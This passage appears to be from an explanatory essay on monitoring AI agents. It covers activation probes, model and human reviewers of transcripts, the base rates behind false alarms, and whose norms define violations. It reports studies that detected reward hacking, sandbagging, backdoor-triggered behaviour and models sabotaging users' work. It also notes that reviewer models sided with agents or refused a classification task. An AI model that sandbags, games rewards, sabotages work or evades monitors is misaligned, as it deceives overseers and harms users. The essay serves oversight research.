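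An earlier study, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), looked for a broader property, whether a conversation could lead to significant harm. That is closer to value-relevance than a list of forbidden topics, but it includes conversations where nobody has done anything wrong, such as a patient asking about a dangerous drug interaction. The researchers trained probes on invented conversations and tested them on other material, including medical records and posts about mental health. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%, but the probe needed only about a millionth of the computation.

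Half of the test cases were high-stakes. If only one in 10,000 had been, the probe would have produced about 43 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones per million cases. The researchers' method of combining detectors also relies on this balance. They sent the cases with scores closest to the median to a language model. This makes sense when half the cases are high-stakes, because the median then lies near the boundary between the two groups. When violations are rare, the median case is clearly harmless, so a system should send the highest-scoring cases to the language model instead.

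Probes can adapt to a new setting with fairly little labelled data. Adding 32 labelled examples from the new material improved McKenzie and colleagues' probes, and with more, they outperformed the best prompted language model. Even so, Engels, one of Kramár's co-authors, recommends using a language model for most classification tasks and sees a role for probes mainly where cost matters or where people can't trust what the model writes.

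The two approaches can also be combined within one model. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) add a question about the text to the prompt and then train a probe on the resulting activations. This works better than either the question or an ordinary probe alone, but it takes extra computation. The model may compute a verdict only because the question was added, but this doesn't matter for oversight as long as the verdict is right.

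### Models and people as reviewers

Language models can read whole transcripts, so they are natural candidates for a later stage. METR (2025) asked them to find reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability) in the records of AI agents. The best models reached AUROCs of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging, and caught 80% to 90% of the cases at a 5% false-alarm rate. Access to the agent's written reasoning greatly improved detection of sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the agent's code. METR cautions that its collection contains few natural examples of misconduct and that these lack diversity.

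Hall and Thompson repeated the test in 2026 with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same false-alarm rate, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Hall and Thompson conclude that such reviewers are unsuitable where people need to catch nearly every case, but very useful for estimating how common misconduct is.

Estimating how common misconduct is does not require knowing which alarms are real. If a reviewer flags a share q of all cases, the share of violations is

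π = (q − f) / (h − f)

With a hit rate of 80%, a false-alarm rate of 5% and 12.5% of cases flagged, the estimated share of violations, π, is 10%. The estimate is reliable only when misconduct is fairly common. If one case in 10,000 were a violation, the reviewer would flag 5.0075% of cases, and even a tiny error in the assumed false-alarm rate would outweigh the 0.0075 points that violations add.

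Reviewing models also have weaknesses that a hit rate does not measure. In the hacking investigation, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. A reviewer that accepts an agent's explanation of why it had permission would overlook the imagined approvals described in the previous section. Some models also refuse the task, as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did when Hall and Thompson tried to have them classify the transcripts.

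Human reviewers can still catch problems that automated auditing misses. Anthropic tested its procedure for auditing new models on three models that would sabotage their users' work. An automated auditing agent identified only one of them. A person found the evidence against the other two by reading some of the transcripts that scored highest for worrying behaviour. The scores narrowed the search, but the automated agent did not draw the right conclusion from them.

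OpenAI now combines all of these in one system for monitoring its own agents. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes activation probes as the lowest layer, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent and an automated investigation, with people responding to the findings.

### Violations that nobody listed

Most of these monitors are supervised, meaning they learned from labelled examples or received a description of what to look for. A supervised detector can reach a low false-alarm rate because it has a definite target, but it may miss a new kind of wrongdoing. An unsupervised detector covers a wider range of cases but also flags harmless ones that are new. If 1% of a million cases were harmless but new, Chen and colleagues' detector, before correction with labels, would raise between 1,200 and 9,200 false alarms on those cases, depending on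 the model.

A 2024 experiment suggests that a probe for a broad concept can recognise violations that nobody has described to it. Anthropic researchers trained models to behave dangerously when a hidden trigger appeared. They then built a probe from generic pairs of texts in which an assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. The probe predicted the bad behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, although the pairs contained no information about the trigger or the behaviour. But deliberately trained behaviour may be easier to detect than misconduct that arises by itself.

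Simple rules for combining supervised and unsupervised detectors don't work well. If a system raises an alarm whenever either detector does, false alarms from an unsupervised detector with a 5% false alarm rate will far outnumber the few correct alarms from a supervised one with a 0.01% rate. If the system requires both to agree, it misses the new kinds of violation that the unsupervised detector was added to catch.

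It would be better to give each detector its own share of the reviewers' time. A team that can read 200 cases a day could spend 150 on the supervised detector's highest scores and 40 on unusual cases. A program would first group similar unusual cases together, as Anthropic did in its search of Mythos Preview's training transcripts, so the team would need to read only one or two from each group. If a group is harmless, the team adds it to the reference set, and the detector stops flagging it as unusual. If the group contains a new kind of violation, its members become labelled examples for the supervised detector. McKenzie and colleagues' results suggest that a few dozen such examples could be enough to help.

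The last ten cases could be ones that no detector flagged, to estimate how many violations the system misses. If one case in 10,000 is a violation, a purely random sample of ten a day would find only about one every three years, so the team would do better to sample heavily from cases that score just below the threshold. If it reads one in 100 of those cases, each violation it finds represents about 100 missed ones, though an estimate based on one or two finds is very uncertain. OpenAI similarly audits its current internal traffic as well as testing its monitors on recorded incidents, which alone would cover only known kinds of failure.

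People's reactions can also reveal unlisted violations. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, uses reasoning models to find failures from how users respond to a chatbot. A complaint can reveal a problem that no developer thought of, and unlike a measure of rarity, it indicates that someone minded. But user reactions can miss harm to other people. If an agent arranges a bribe at a user's request, the user will be pleased, and the competitors who lose the contract never see the conversation.

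### Whose norms set the labels

Every supervised detector reflects somebody's decisions about what counts as a violation. Cybersecurity experts labelled much of the data for the Gemini probes. Anthropic's system follows a written set of rules about weapons. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each text from 1 to 10, checked some of the labels by hand, and discarded texts with ratings from 4 to 7 or low confidence. Discarding unclear cases makes a test cleaner, but a working monitor has to score those cases too, and people probably disagree about them most.

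There is little dispute about whether a chatbot should help someone build a nerve-gas weapon, but much more about gifts from suppliers, jokes at work or what an employee may tell a journalist. If only managers label the disputed cases, the detector will learn what managers object to, and it may treat a complaint to a regulator as disloyalty. If only employees label them, it may miss something that customers consider a betrayal. Using a language model without giving it any rules does not avoid choosing whose norms to apply, because the model then applies whatever mixture it picked up in training.

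Choosing the threshold also requires a value judgement. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a miss, and 25 times as bad as a false alarm on a harmless security question. That is reasonable for a product with many ordinary users, but it means security professionals get more of the false alarms. A hospital that monitors access to patient records might weight the errors differently.

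People who label cases can say whether they object to an act themselves or whether they think others in their group would. A detector meant to respect local norms usually needs the second answer. But if most people privately dislike a rule and wrongly believe that others support it, which is called pluralistic ignorance, the detector would help enforce that rule. Asking both questions would reveal the gap. Even if opinion is measured accurately, a majority may see nothing wrong with mistreating an unpopular minority, so reviewers may want to protect certain rights regardless of how many people object to a breach.

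Labels also go out of date. Suppose a company's detector starts to flag more gifts than it did last year. Employees may be accepting more gifts or describing them differently, or the detector may be applying a standard that people have since dropped. The company can check whether the norm has changed by asking a new group of people to judge last year's cases. If the new group is chosen in the same way as the old one, a shift in the answers is more likely to reflect a change in standards than a difference between the groups. Updating a prompted model may take only a new sentence in its instructions, while a probe needs new labelled examples. A detector may also become less reliable when a model is optimised against it, so a good result from last year does not guarantee good performance now.

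### Disagreement as a reason to flag a case

A detector could estimate what share of each group would object, instead of giving everyone the same verdict. For example, a hypothetical company might have two equally large offices in different countries.

| Act | Office A objects | Office B objects | Overall | Disagreement within offices | Disagreement between offices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a colleague's medical file | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.05 | 0 |
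| Accepting a case of wine from a supplier | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Messaging a colleague late at night | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |

If a share p of people object, the variance of their answers is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%. It divides into two parts:

p(1 − p) = average of p_g(1 − p_g) + average of (p_g − p)²

where p_g is the share who object in group g. The first part measures disagreement within the groups and the second disagreement between them. The wine and the late message have the same overall share of objections, so a detector trained on majority labels would treat them alike. But they call for different responses. Someone has to decide which office's rule applies to the wine, perhaps the rule of the country where the supplier is bidding for a contract. For the late message there is no shared rule in either office, so calling it a violation would take one side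 of an open question.

The strongest reason to flag contested cases is that a more accurate detector cannot resolve them, and a confident score hides the disagreement from the reviewer. Flagging these cases leaves the decision to people who have the authority to make it and can be asked to explain it.

The practical objection is that reviewers would have too many alarms to check. If 2% of a million cases were contested, they would face 20,000 more, most of them about trivial things. They could limit this by reviewing only the contested cases with serious consequences, or by reviewing kinds of act instead of individual cases. One decision about gifts of wine could then apply to hundreds of emails, until somebody has reason to reopen it.

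The estimates of disagreement should come from people, at least at first. Strimling and colleagues' results suggest that language models can agree because they share the same errors, so agreement among several models is weak evidence that people agree. The number of people needed is manageable. With 20 randomly chosen people from each office, the share who object in each has a standard error of at most 11 percentage points. A sample of that size can't reliably distinguish 50% from 60%, but it is enough to show that people in the two offices see the wine differently.
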